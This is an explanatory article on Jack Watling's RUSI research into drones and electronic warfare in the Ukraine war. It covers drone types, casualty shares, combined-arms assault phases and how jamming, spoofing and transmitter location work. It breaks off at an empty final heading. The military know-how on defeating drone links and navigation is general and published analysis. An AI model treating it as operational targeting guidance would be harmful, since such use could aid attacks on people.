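# Jack Watling on drones, autonomy and electronic warfare in the Ukraine war

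## Watling's fieldwork and the drones it describes

Jack Watling is a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He has worked in Ukraine throughout Russia's full-scale invasion, which began in February 2022. Much of his writing since then is about drones, which RUSI's papers usually call uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs). Because most drones depend on radio, he also writes about electronic warfare, which means detecting, disrupting or deceiving the enemy's use of radio signals and protecting one's own.

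Both armies now rely on small, cheap drones to watch the front and strike across it. Ukraine greatly expanded its drone production during 2024, partly because other weapons were running short. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) estimated that Ukraine could systematically target Russian forces in a belt of about 30 km. He thinks drones have transformed the battlefield but achieve most when an army uses them together with tanks, artillery and other established weapons, whereas some observers hold that drones have made those weapons obsolete. Watling bases much of his case on his own fieldwork.

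### Career and papers

Watling began as a journalist. He worked for Reuters, *The Atlantic* and the *Guardian*, and was shortlisted for a European Press Prize award in 2016, according to the *Jack Watling* page of the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute where he has been a fellow. His doctorate was on British policy towards civil wars in the early twentieth century. He was for some years Senior Research Fellow for Land Warfare at RUSI, whose current profile, *Dr Jack Watling*, gives his post as Senior Research Fellow for Applied Military Sciences. He has worked extensively with the Ukrainian armed forces and works closely with the British military on how it expects to fight, so he is not a detached observer of either. His book *The Arms of the Future* (2023) is about the risks new weapons create in close combat and how armies might reorganise to meet them. A second book, *Statecraft*,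 followed in 2026.

Seven papers carry most of his findings on drones and jamming:

- November 2022: *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, which he wrote with the Ukrainian general Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Oleksandr Danylyuk and his RUSI colleague Nick Reynolds, covers the first five months of the invasion.
- May 2023: *Meatgrinder*, with Reynolds, describes Russian tactics in the second year.
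- April 2024: Bronk and Watling (2024), in *Mass Precision Strike*, work out which drones an army needs, what each can do for its price, and what organisation has to stand behind them. Justin Bronk is RUSI's specialist in air power.
- January 2025: Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, explain electronic warfare to soldiers who do not specialise in it. Noah Sylvia is an analyst at RUSI.
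- February 2025: RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, by Watling and Reynolds, surveys what changed in 2024 and where military aid to Ukraine could improve.
- October 2025: *Emergent Approaches*, by Watling alone, describes how a handful of Ukrainian units combine drones with artillery, armour and infantry in the attack.
- November 2026: RUSI's *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion*, by Watling and Robert Tollast, asks what British and other NATO infantry should take from all this.

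### How Watling gathers his evidence

According to the footnotes in *Emergent Approaches*, Watling talked regularly with brigades holding the front line. He also observed three assault regiments or battalions, two drone regiments, and two brigades pioneering new equipment. His contacts ranged from platoons to operational headquarters and included the defence ministry's offices for innovation and testing. In August 2025 he watched command post staff track radio emissions across the battlefield, observed officers planning attacks, inspected artillery positions and interviewed tank crews.

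Ukrainian officials also showed him unpublished records, including intelligence assessments of battle damage, counts of Russian tanks reported to the General Staff, and statistics on which weapons had hit what during 2025. These records are probably his most valuable evidence. Citing the damage assessments, Watling reports that Ukrainian analysts put the number of Russian artillery pieces destroyed by drones at about half of what Ukraine publicly claims, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the guns. This figure is more credible because an army has little reason to invent one that reduces its own successes. But outsiders cannot read the files, check how the analysts counted, or find out which records Watling was not shown.

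Some of the other papers draw on a wider range of evidence. For *Mass Precision Strike*, Bronk and Watling experimented with most classes of military drone that NATO countries own and visited factories and test sites. They assessed Russian capability partly by examining Russian and Iranian drones and a captured Russian jammer called Shipovnik-Aero, which gave them evidence that did not depend on Ukrainian officers' accounts. Military and commercial secrecy kept them from attributing many of their data points, so they cited supporting public material where they could. Watling and Sylvia add observations from Israel and from exercises in the United States and elsewhere, along with interviews in eight countries, including Finland, Norway and Australia. The 2026 infantry paper is partly a design exercise. It draws on interviews with Ukrainian commanders and data from the war, but it examines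 a typical British light infantry battalion of 561 people, according to Forces News' *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel*.

Watling and Reynolds describe the February 2025 paper as research notes and "not an academic study", which is a fair description of the fieldwork generally. The fieldwork is expert reporting, closer to a good military attaché's reports home than to a survey with a sampling plan, and there is no dataset that another researcher could use to repeat the analysis.

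For *Emergent Approaches*, Watling chose units that had been disproportionately successful, and he says he is not describing how most units operate. He also leaves out the units' names and how many weapons they expect to need, for security reasons. The paper is therefore good evidence of what capable, well-supported troops can do, but weak evidence of how often ordinary brigades manage it or what they would need to attempt it.

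Ukrainian officers estimate that successful attacks using the paper's methods lose about 5% of the force in favourable terrain and 10% in unfavourable terrain, compared with up to 50% in unsuccessful assaults that do not use them. Watling notes that the sample is small and that the figures come from two commanders who both developed and applied the tactics. He does not mention that the comparison is between successful attacks with the methods and failed attacks without them. Failed attacks usually lose more of the force whatever the method, so some of the gap would exist even if the tactics made no difference.

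Watling has had access to Ukrainian forces but not to Russian ones. His account of Russian infiltration tactics draws on footage of Russian groups and interviews with Ukrainian brigade staffs. These sources are reasonably good evidence of what Russian soldiers visibly do, but much weaker evidence of what Russian commanders intend, what shortages they face, or how they judge their own drones. His Ukrainian sources also want shells, vehicles and spare parts from allies, and his papers advise allies on what to send. Nothing suggests that these sources misled him, but they probably spoke most about the shortages that worried them most.

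Finally, the findings go out of date quickly. Bronk and Watling estimate that a drone force has to update its software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures. A judgement made in August 2025 about a particular guidance system may describe equipment that has since been replaced several times.

### The kinds of drone

Bronk and Watling blame much confused argument on the looseness of the word "drone". The word covers scouts that fit in a hand as well as the American RQ-4 Global Hawk, which is comparable in size to a regional airliner and costs more than $100 million. They particularly criticise writers who describe a quadcopter costing about $2,500 and then credit it with abilities that are unlikely to be available for less than about $80,000.

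Physics explains much of the variety. Rotors let a drone hover, turn sharply and take off from a small clearing, but a fixed-wing aircraft of the same size and price carries a given load further. Extending the range of either is expensive because a bigger battery needs a bigger airframe, which takes more power to keep in the air and so needs a still bigger battery. Bronk and Watling cite a 2020 review for the figure that batteries store around 260 times less energy than petrol of the same weight. A battery also weighs as much flat as it does full, whereas an aircraft with an engine gets lighter as it burns fuel. No single design can do everything cheaply, so armies fly several. In 2024 Bronk and Watling sorted them into five classes, by task and by how far behind the front they operate. Watling's 2025 paper uses simpler categories, closer to what Ukrainian units were flying.

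Reconnaissance drones send back video of the battlefield. Commanders use them to find targets, correct artillery fire and plan movement, and a company headquarters will normally keep one over its own infantry to coordinate them. Some also relay radio messages or mark a target with a laser so that a guided shell can home in on it. Watling considers this constant observation, with the video shared and analysed across the force, the most transformative element of the war. A crew can have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, which prevents it from moving quickly when the enemy detects its transmissions.

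FPV ("first-person view") drones are small attack aircraft that a pilot flies into the target using live video from the drone's camera. They are cheap enough to use against a single soldier or a light buggy, targets that would once not have justified a gun crew revealing its position. They can also hit moving targets. Ukrainian units keep some in the air without a target because defenders who can hear or see them tend to stay where they are. Other FPVs ram slow, low-flying Russian reconnaissance drones. According to Ukrainian armed forces statistics, most FPV kills occur within 3 km either side of Ukraine's forward fighting positions, a much shorter reach than the 30 km belt might suggest.

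Bomber drones carry heavier munitions than an FPV can, drop them, and fly home. They are vulnerable to gunfire from the ground, so crews usually fly them at night. Watling ranks them among Ukraine's deadliest weapons. They also lay mines on supply routes, place radio relays, and bring ammunition, water, food, batteries and medical supplies to soldiers whom a truck could not safely reach.

"Powered bomb" is Watling's term for a one-way attack drone that finds its target without a pilot. It may navigate by satellite, by measuring its own movement from a known starting point (inertial navigation), by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map, or by tracking its movement through successive camera images. Some versions home in on their targets' radio emissions. Ukrainian units told Watling that powered bombs have a low success rate, that defenders intercept them easily, and that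 many targets are too solid for their warheads. He still thinks they are worth having if they are cheap and plentiful enough. A volley will probably not destroy a valuable target, but it forces the defenders to reveal their air defences and use up interceptors, and a heavier missile can follow.

### The three radio signals

A drone may depend on three kinds of radio signal: control commands going up to it, video coming down from it, and satellite navigation.

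The pilot's transmitter sends commands to a receiver on the drone. These links generally need line of sight, so a hill or the horizon will cut them off unless a relay passes the signal on. The signal also weakens with distance. As a drone flies into enemy territory, its receiver gets further from the friendly transmitter and closer to any hostile one, which is the basic reason commands are easier to jam deep behind the front than near it.

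Video goes the other way, from a transmitter on the drone to a receiver near the pilot. Jamming acts on receivers, and the video receiver is on the friendly side of the line, so a drone can lose its pilot's commands and still send back pictures. The enemy may be able to watch them too. Ukrainian units intercept the feeds of Russian drones to learn what the drones are about to attack.

An FPV pilot also needs video with almost no delay. In Watling's example of a two-second delay, a ground supply robot moving at 12–15 km/h travels seven or eight metres before its driver sees what has happened, and the driver can cope. A drone flying at, say, 100 km/h travels about 55 metres, and Watling expects that its pilot would probably crash. Satellite links are hard to jam but add delay, so they are better suited to sending a drone new orders than to steering it from moment to moment.

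A drone can find its position by satellite without a pilot. Satellites such as those of the American GPS system continuously broadcast their position and the exact time of sending. The drone's receiver records when each signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to that satellite. But the receiver's clock is never quite right, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the clock error. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, which makes them vulnerable to jamming and to spoofing, in which someone sends false signals that the receiver takes for real ones.

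Each kind of drone needs a different mix of commands, video and satellite navigation. A reconnaissance drone is of little use in real time without its video link, and it must know its own position for artillery to hit the targets it films. An FPV drone needs commands and video but can do without satellites, because its pilot can navigate by looking at the ground. A powered bomb needs neither link, though it may need satellites for much of its flight. Fibre-optic drones carry commands and video through a thin cable that unspools behind them, so the pilot's link uses no radio, but the enemy can still find and strike the pilot.

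## Whether drones can replace artillery and infantry

Almost everyone who studies the war agrees that drones have changed it, but they disagree about what an army can safely give up once it has enough drones.

### Three positions

Some Ukrainian commanders and Western advocates argue that armies should be rebuilt around drones because drones now do most of the killing. Casualty figures are their best evidence. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites an estimate by the French Institute of International Relations that drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) also puts the share at around 80%. Rob Lee, who studies the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, asked Ukrainian brigade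 commanders in October 2025 what the share was. He recalled on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* podcast in May 2026 that a couple of them answered 100%.

Sutton (2026), in *The drone revolution is different at sea to on land*, dismisses the remaining sceptics as people who interpret what they see to fit "legacy thinking". He argues that FPVs favour the defender on land because attackers have to move forward to take ground, and drones can hit them whether they come in tanks or on scooters. The British Army has adopted a "20-40-40" plan under which, according to the Ukrainian outlet Espreso, single-use attack drones would make up 40% of the force, reusable drones another 40%, and heavy equipment such as tanks and artillery the remaining 20%.

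Watling agrees that drones are indispensable, but said in Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield* that they are not "in, and of themselves, the future". He argues that FPVs have weaknesses an enemy can exploit when they are the main threat. They do not fly in bad weather, their warheads are too small for many targets, and soldiers can protect a position against them fairly easily. Defending against shells, tanks and infantry as well is harder, because what protects an enemy from one threat may expose him to another.

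Jajcay (2025) takes the most sceptical view of FPVs. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* describes his six months in Donbas as a foreign volunteer on an FPV team. A former Slovak officer, he arrived excited about the weapon and left thinking that mortars could do most of its work faster and for less money. He would advise NATO armies not to buy FPVs in their current state.

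### What 100 FPV launches achieve

Watling and Reynolds reported in their February 2025 RUSI survey of the previous year's fighting that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, and that most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them.

If Ukrainian pilots launch 100 FPVs at armoured vehicles, between 20 and 40 arrive, and fewer than half of those destroy the target. Each destroyed vehicle therefore takes more than five drones at the better arrival rate and more than ten at the worse one, assuming that armoured vehicles are about as easy to reach as other targets. Jajcay puts the cost of a sortie at about $500, so even ten drones cost only about $5,000, which is very little for an armoured vehicle. The low success rate is a more serious problem when time is short, since a column crossing a field may reach cover before the tenth drone gets there.

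Yet Watling and Reynolds also attributed 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to tactical drones. This is compatible with the low share of FPVs that reach their targets because Ukraine flies so many. Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025), cites President Zelensky's figure of over 2 million FPVs produced in 2024. If Ukraine launched only half of those and 20–40% arrived, 200,000 to 400,000 would have reached their targets. The 60–70% figure also counts damaged as well as destroyed systems and includes other tactical drones as well as FPVs, so it does not show that FPVs alone destroy most of the equipment Russia loses.

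Jajcay kept his own statistics, which are close to Watling's. On 43% of sorties, his team's drone hit the intended target and its warhead exploded. The rate fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. About a quarter of the drones could not take off.

His more damaging observation is that most sorties went against targets that a mortar or a bomber drone had already hit. Only a single-digit percentage of missions succeeded and could not have been carried out by anything but an FPV. In the best conditions, an FPV strike took about 15 minutes from request to impact, whereas a good mortar crew needs less than five. He could not remember hitting anything beyond mortar range.

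These records come from one team in one of the most heavily contested sectors, so they are probably better evidence about that sector than about FPVs in general. The price comparison also slightly favors the mortar. Jajcay compares a $500 sortie with a mortar shell costing less than $100, but a crew may well need several shells to hit a small target. Watling reports that Ukrainian planners allow eight to ten artillery rounds to be sure of destroying even a soft target. The finding about second strikes is harder to discount. If it holds elsewhere, some of the hits counted in the drones' share of losses are on targets that another weapon had already successfully hit.

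### What constant observation changed

Counting kills by weapon also leaves out the drones that find the targets. A gun crew that hits a vehicle has usually relied on a drone to find it, but the statistics list the hit only under the gun. Watling says observation is nearly total within 3 km of the front and decreases towards 15 km.

Armies used to attack by massing tanks, infantry and artillery at one point faster than the defender could respond. Ukraine trained to do this for its 2023 offensive. Now the defender sees the force gathering, and Ukrainian units routinely lay mines across the expected route while the Russians are still assembling. Drones and artillery can hit the mine-clearing vehicles before they reach the front, leaving the rest of the column no safe way through. Troops who break into the defences need more ammunition, and the trucks that supply them are easier targets than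 the troops themselves. So attacks tend to lose momentum before the defence collapses.

Tanks have become much rarer as a result. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. Watling adds that Russia has since brought more back for planned attacks.

Artillery crews now dig each gun into a tree line behind mesh screens, check the sky for drones before firing, and very rarely fire more than ten rounds in one mission. Watling considers guns highly survivable with these precautions. He is probably right, but a gun hidden for most of the day cannot deliver the sustained barrages of 2022. This supports the advocates' view that drones have reduced what artillery can do.

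### The "wall of drones" and the hunt for pilots

Ukraine came to depend on drones after its 2023 offensive failed. Brigades were stuck at the front without enough recruits to relieve them, and politics in Washington interrupted the supply of American weapons. Drones were effective, and Ukraine could build them itself. Watling calls the resulting 30 km belt a "wall of drones".

Russia has responded by targeting Ukrainian drone pilots. Russian drones search for them, along with radars, jammers, command posts and guns. Artillery, rockets, glide bombs, one-way attack drones and fibre-optic FPVs then strike what they find. Killing pilots helps Russia, but so does forcing the others back, because FPVs launched from further behind the front can't fly as far into the Russian side, and fewer reconnaissance drones can stay over the area where Russia plans to attack.

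Russian infantry help expose Ukrainian drone pilots. Groups of two to five soldiers walk towards Ukrainian positions behind thermal sheeting, which hides their body heat from infrared cameras, while a command post watches by drone and directs them by radio. Ukrainian crews have to search the ground in front of their own lines for these groups, which gives Russia more chances to locate the crews.

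Bronk dates the improvement in Russia's methods particularly from the founding of Rubicon, its specialist drone centre, in summer 2024. He reports that casualties among Ukrainian drone operators rose quickly through the spring and summer of 2025. Watling thinks Ukraine made the Russians' task easier by relying on fewer kinds of weapon, which let them concentrate on defeating one. He also blames the shortage of Ukrainian infantry for gaps that Russian soldiers could walk through. The shortage soon grew worse, and The Moscow Times (2025) reported in December that defences around Siversk, which had held for more than three years, had collapsed within weeks because there were too few soldiers.

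### How an assault divides the work

Watling's best evidence for combined arms is the way a few successful Ukrainian units attack. He compiled the method from several officers' descriptions, so it is not official doctrine. An attack has about seven phases and usually takes five to ten days.

| Phase | Purpose | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Find the guns, air defences, pilots, jammers and supply routes that support the sector | Reconnaissance drones and radio interception, once Ukrainian units have thinned out Russian reconnaissance |
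| Isolate | Destroy that support and cut off supplies | Laser-guided shells for hard targets, drones for soft ones, mines laid by bomber drones |
| Degrade | Hit positions, command posts and ammunition inside the sector | FPVs and bomber drones |
| Fix | Stop the defenders moving | FPVs circling overhead, many without a target |
| Suppress | Keep the defenders from firing as the assault begins | Artillery, rockets, jamming, guns on ground robots |
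| Close and destroy | Clear the positions | Infantry, tanks and armoured carriers |
| Consolidate | Hold the ground | Fresh infantry in newly dug positions, supplied by drones and ground robots |

Drones carry out most of the tasks in the first four phases but far fewer once the assault starts, mainly because of the conditions during the attack rather than shortages. Commanders try to attack in bad weather and at thermal crossover, the time of day when the ground and the objects on it are at similar temperatures and infrared cameras lose contrast. Both conditions hinder the defenders' drones. The attackers also jam heavily, which disrupts their own FPVs. Unguided artillery still works in these conditions if the gunners have already worked out the range to each position, and it can collapse a dugout that an FPV would barely damage.

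Tanks then fire at defenders who show themselves, and draw attacks away from the infantry. A tank with added protection can take 10–15 FPV drone hits and remain repairable. One platoon that Watling observed had used the same four captured Russian tanks for more than a year, although its crews expected two to 12 hits per operation.

By contrast, Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian platoon commander, told Reuters that his tank now sits under netting near the front and works as a stationary gun. He thinks armies should replace some of their tanks with more long-range artillery, which hardly supports replacing guns with drones.

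The claimed loss rates, 5–10% against up to 50%, are the weakest part of the case. Watling warns that they come from a sample of two commanders. Units can also call off an operation at any phase if conditions turn against them, which is a real advantage but means that many of the attacks most likely to go badly never become assaults and are not counted in the average.

### Whether drones are better or simply available

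Drones may dominate in Ukraine because they are the best weapon for the job, or because Ukraine is short of shells, guns and soldiers. If shortages are the reason, an army with fuller stocks would be unwise to copy Ukraine's mix of drones, artillery and infantry.

Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told Watling that Ukraine uses FPVs very inefficiently because it lacks alternatives, and could use them much better alongside a wider range of weapons. Drone officers have an interest in promoting drones, so their criticism is more persuasive than the same complaint from a gunner. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, similarly describes an outnumbered army increasingly using machines to hold the front. In a RUSI podcast interview, *Why Drones Can’t Replace Traditional Firepower* (2025), Bronk says that Ukraine's over-dependence on drones came "out of necessity".

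As an example of what artillery can do, Watling cites an engagement in which five guided shells hit three tanks in two minutes. At the rates in the February 2025 survey, destroying three tanks with FPVs would take more than 15 launches, and possibly more than 30. The artillery example is a single engagement, though, which Watling presumably picked because it went well. Ukraine also depended on the United States for some of its guided shells, and by late 2025 they were running short.

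Bronk argues that the drones' success depends partly on other weapons. Minefields restrict where Russian troops can go, and artillery and missiles force them to spread out, which leaves them more exposed to drones. If NATO bought drones instead of rebuilding its stocks of shells and missiles, Russian troops would find the drones easier to deal with. Russian troops have also had more practice at stopping drones than any other army. Bronk would rather NATO invested in aircraft that can suppress Russia's air defences and then drop guided bombs costing $20,000–30,000 each. He sees drones mainly as a way to help those aircraft and the artillery get through. The plan depends on gaining access to the air, which neither side has managed over Ukraine, and Bronk accepts that European air forces would need urgent investment to achieve this.

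Necessity cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Russia has greatly expanded its drone force while keeping its artillery and glide bombs. According to Bronk, it now deploys even more small drones than Ukraine does. Russia would be unlikely to do this if drones were only a substitute for missing shells.

Whether drones can replace artillery seems to depend on the task. FPVs are probably the better weapon for steady attrition on a static front, where it matters little that they take 15 minutes to arrive, and they are cheap enough to use against single soldiers. When vehicles are about to break through, or friendly infantry are about to enter a trench, commanders need an immediate and heavy effect, and the evidence is stronger for artillery and guided missiles.

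### The 2026 shift in the drone balance

Bronk's case in 2025 also relied on Ukraine still losing ground despite its skill with drones. This argument is much weaker now, because the Russian advance had largely stalled by spring 2026. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia took 141 square kilometres in April, while Ukraine's defence minister put Russian losses that month at 35,203 killed or seriously wounded. That would be about 250 casualties per square kilometre, although the casualty figure comes from one side in the war. In September, *Inside Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi That Sees Its Troops Gaining Ground* (Altman, 2026) reported a Ukrainian colonel's account of slow Ukrainian advances in the east.

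Lee believes Russia narrowed the gap in drones during 2025 but Ukraine then pulled ahead again. One reason was that in early 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian units from using Starlink, its satellite internet service, which they had been fitting to attack drones. Ukraine uses Starlink to control drones and share their video. Russia also struggled to find pilots. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that Russia reached only 16% of its target over four months of recruiting students. Rubicon lowered its entry standards to grow, and many ordinary Russian brigades lost their drone teams to a new central force.

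Ukraine also built far more drones for targets between 20 and 200 km behind the front. Zelensky said in May that Ukraine was carrying out twice as many strikes beyond 20 km as in March, and four times as many as in February. One of the new drones, the FP-2, carries a 107 kg warhead, and Lee says it can collapse a building. These developments at least partly contradict Watling's 2025 argument against powered bombs, which was that a drone big enough to destroy solid targets would be too expensive and too easy to intercept.

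The rest of his case has held up better. Lee credits the improvement to several things besides drones, including a hard winter that made infiltration difficult and a reform that gave each senior headquarters fewer brigades to manage. The advantage may not last, since Russia is working on ways to jam Starlink. Ukraine's attacks in early 2026 also looked much like the ones Watling described, with assault units locating the Russian teams, suppressing them with artillery or rockets, and using drones to gain a local advantage. Near Huliaipole they opened a breach in the Russian line, but Lee says they lacked the troops to advance further through it.

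Attacks without infantry may eventually challenge Watling's view that infantry take ground. In November 2026 a Russian unit released footage that it said showed 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking its positions with no soldiers alongside them, according to Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers*. Such an attack would seriously challenge his view only if the robots, or soldiers following them, could then hold the ground.

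### How many soldiers drones need

Drones have let Ukraine hold its front with few infantry. Lee estimates an average of five or six per kilometre. He says they often have orders not to shoot unless Russian soldiers come within 20 or 30 metres, because firing reveals their position. The chief surgeon of the corps defending Pokrovsk told him that small arms caused only about 2% of its casualties. Yet none of the brigades Lee has spoken to thinks it has enough infantry.

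Armies that struggle to recruit may hope that drones can make up for the shortage of soldiers, but not all of them are moving in that direction. The US Army is phasing out an experimental drone and robot assault battalion in a "back-to-basics" push, according to TechRadar's *US Army is phasing out its futuristic drone and robot assault battalion*. However, an army can drop a unit for reasons that have little to do with how well the unit fights.

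In their November 2026 RUSI paper on the infantry battalion, Watling and Tollast conclude that drones change what a battalion's soldiers do without reducing how many it needs. This is compatible with Lee's account of a thinly held front, because many of the people missing from the trenches are working further back. Tollast told Forces News that a pilot credited with 300 kills is supported by radio specialists who choose antennas, people who understand concealment, and others who dig the crew's position. The drones also need maintenance, supplies and protection from the Russian methods that have killed many Ukrainian operators.

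The conclusion depends on what the battalion is for. Watling and Tollast want it to keep its mortars, anti-tank weapons and enough infantry to take ground as well as hold it. An army that meant only to defend a line might manage with fewer people. Unless the 561-strong British battalion they examined grows, the people for its drone teams will have to come from its other companies and platoons.

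## How jamming works and what it has done to drones

Drone teams need radio specialists partly because the enemy tries to jam their signals. A jammer transmits so strongly that a receiver cannot pick out the intended signal. Watling and Sylvia explain the effect of jamming in terms of a signal's frequency, its alignment (the direction it travels in) and its power.

### Frequency, alignment and power

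A jammer has to cover the frequency the drone's receiver is using. The pilot can escape by changing frequency, and some radios hop between frequencies many times a second in a pattern known only to the two ends of the link. The jamming crew can try to follow the hops or jam a wider band, but widening the band leaves less power on each frequency.

Alignment matters because an antenna can work better in some directions than others. If the drone's antenna points back towards the pilot, it picks up less from a jammer ahead. A jamming crew can also aim its antenna, which puts more power on the drone and less on friendly radios nearby.

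When two signals share a frequency and a direction, the stronger one on arrival tends to drown out the other. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from Watling and Sylvia, that a pilot and an enemy jammer are 11 km apart, with equally powerful transmitters and identical antennas. When the drone is 1 km from the pilot and 10 km from the jammer, the pilot's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the jammer's. By the time the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 1 km from the jammer, the ratio is reversed.

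To match the jammer's signal strength at the drone again, the pilot would need 100 times the power or a relay within 1 km of the drone. Real links do not fail exactly when the two signals are equal, and a good frequency-hopping radio can work through a stronger jamming signal. But the example shows why an FPV's link tends to fail near the target. Descending adds to the risk, because trees or a rise in the ground can block the pilot's signal just as the drone gets closest to the jammer.

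Satellite navigation signals are even weaker when they reach the drone. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so a jammer 10 km from the drone is 2,000 times closer. If both transmitted at the same power, and ignoring antenna differences, the jammer's signal would arrive four million times stronger.

### Spoofing and attacks on one type of signal

Jamming deprives a receiver of information, while spoofing sends it a false position and time at higher power than the satellites' signals, so that it calculates the wrong location. Spoofing can be more damaging because the drone may fly to the wrong place, whereas a drone that loses its satellite signal may switch to inertial navigation, which drifts but starts from a correct position.

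*Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Watling and Bronk, 2024) gives the example of a drone that receives a false altitude higher than its real one and descends into the ground. Smaller errors can also help the defender. If a reconnaissance drone gets its own position slightly wrong, it may report the wrong coordinates for a target, and the enemy may waste a missile on them.

Better receivers make both methods harder. An antenna with eight elements can compare the directions signals arrive from, which can expose a spoofer on the ground because its signals don't come from where the satellites are. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, reports that Russia's improved navigation equipment has pushed electronic warfare towards spoofing and towards corrupted data that overloads the receiver's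 processing.

Corrupting data is one example of what Watling and Sylvia call a protocol-based attack. Specialists study how one type of equipment responds to signals and design a transmission that makes it malfunction. This can take much less power than drowning the signal out. Some attacks also insert harmful software, whose effects last after the transmission stops. But specialists usually need captured equipment or good recordings to prepare a protocol-based attack, and the enemy's next software update may defeat it. Watling and Bronk therefore treat these attacks as an occasional opportunity and ordinary jamming as something a unit can count on.

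### What the early figures measured

The sharpest fall in accuracy on record is that of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Watling and Sylvia report that 70% of rounds hit the intended target when Ukraine first used it, and that most misses happened because troops had reported the wrong coordinates. By August 2023 only 6% hit, which they attribute to Russian electronic warfare. Ukrainian crews then needed about 17 rounds per hit on average, up from one or two.

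The result applies mainly to weapons that depend on satellite navigation, including some powered bombs, and much less to FPVs, whose pilots can see where they are going. Jamming also did not make all guided artillery useless. Watling reports that it cannot affect the laser-guided shells that Ukrainian units use against hard targets.

The best-known drone figures come from RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, which draws on Ukrainian General Staff data for February to July 2022. About 90% of the drones Ukraine used in those months were destroyed. A quadcopter lasted around three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone around six. The risk of losing a drone on any one flight was therefore much lower than 90%, roughly one in three for a quadcopter and one in six for a fixed-wing drone.

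Only about a third of drone missions succeeded. Jamming was a common cause of failure, and Russian forces also dazzled cameras and struck control stations. Some crews tried to avoid detection by flying without transmitting and collecting the pictures after landing, but by then the target had often moved. Other drones reached the chosen place, but there was nothing there. RUSI calls the report "testimony" because it could not publish much of the underlying material.

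RUSI's *Meatgrinder* put Ukrainian losses in spring 2023 at about 10,000 drones a month and named interference with navigation as one contributor. Without the number of flights, this total cannot show how likely a drone was to be lost on a given flight. It is also a poor guide to current losses, because Ukraine's FPV production averaged more than 160,000 a month in 2024 and an FPV is lost even when its attack succeeds.

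### From large jammers to small ones

In the Donbas in 2022, Russia set up as many as ten electronic warfare complexes on 20 km of front. They disrupted navigation, attacked drones and aircraft, and located Ukrainian transmitters for Russian artillery to target. By spring 2023 Russia had about one major system for every 10 km of front, usually some 7 km behind the line. It had also given platoons of roughly 30 soldiers their own equipment for stopping drones. Ukrainian forces judged that each line infantry platoon had at least one such system, usually including a directional jammer.

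The fall in large systems therefore did not mean less Russian jamming. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a significant expansion of Russian electronic warfare in the war's second year. Small jammers also need less power because they are closer to the drone. By the square law, a jammer 500 m away needs only about one two-hundredth of the power of one 7 km away to have the same effect. A small jammer's short range matters less if the unit using it only has to protect itself.

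Ukraine has moved the same way. Watling and Sylvia wrote in January 2025 that electronic warfare systems there had become company-level equipment, one level above the platoon. By that autumn, Watling found that Ukrainian forces had largely replaced big, dedicated electronic warfare vehicles with scattered antennas and power units. Crews could run these from a generator, a vehicle or the mains, and quickly replace damaged parts.

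Software-defined radios make this easier. Software controls how they transmit and receive, so with a suitable antenna and enough power the same radio can carry messages, listen for the enemy or jam. Watling and Sylvia want the British Army to have roughly one radio equipped for electronic warfare in each platoon, introduced brigade by brigade because of the cost. Specialists could study a new Russian drone and send the platoons a software update to counter it, so soldiers would not have to design attacks themselves.

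### Finding drones and pilots by their signals

Electronic warfare also includes listening for radio signals. Watling considers this the most reliable way to track enemy positions and drones without transmitting a signal that could reveal the listener. Ukrainian units supplement it with microphones that pick up the sound of motors and propellers.

A drone's signal and flight path together can also indicate its purpose. According to Watling and Bronk, a drone that hovers and transmits continuously is probably on reconnaissance. One that transmits continuously while flying low on a set course is probably an FPV heading for a target. A fast drone that holds a steady course and transmits little is more likely to be a one-way attack drone with a programmed route.

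A single directional antenna gives only a line along which the transmitter must be. A second antenna elsewhere gives another line, and the transmitter is near where the two cross. A third reduces the error. For most of 2022 and early 2023, Ukraine had too few people and sets to use more than two positions in a sector, so it located transmitters less precisely. An error of one degree at 10 km is about 175 m, too much for a strike on a dugout.

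*Meatgrinder* reports that Russian artillery took three to five minutes to hit a target that a reconnaissance drone had found, but 20–30 minutes after an electronic detection. The difference is probably partly because a drone often has to confirm the location of an electronic detection before anyone fires.

Pilots are vulnerable to the same methods. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) describe how Rubicon, the Russian drone centre, searches for the powerful antennas that Ukrainian crews use. They think this is probably essential to finding camouflaged teams. Raising the transmitter's power helps crews control the drone through jamming but makes the antenna easier to find. A strike on the antenna can cut the link even if the crew survives in a shelter some distance away.

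Jamming crews face the same danger, since a jammer is a strong transmitter. Watling and Bronk say a unit cannot jam continuously from one place and has to pass the task between several jammers, so that each is silent part of the time.

### Where jamming fits in a layered defence

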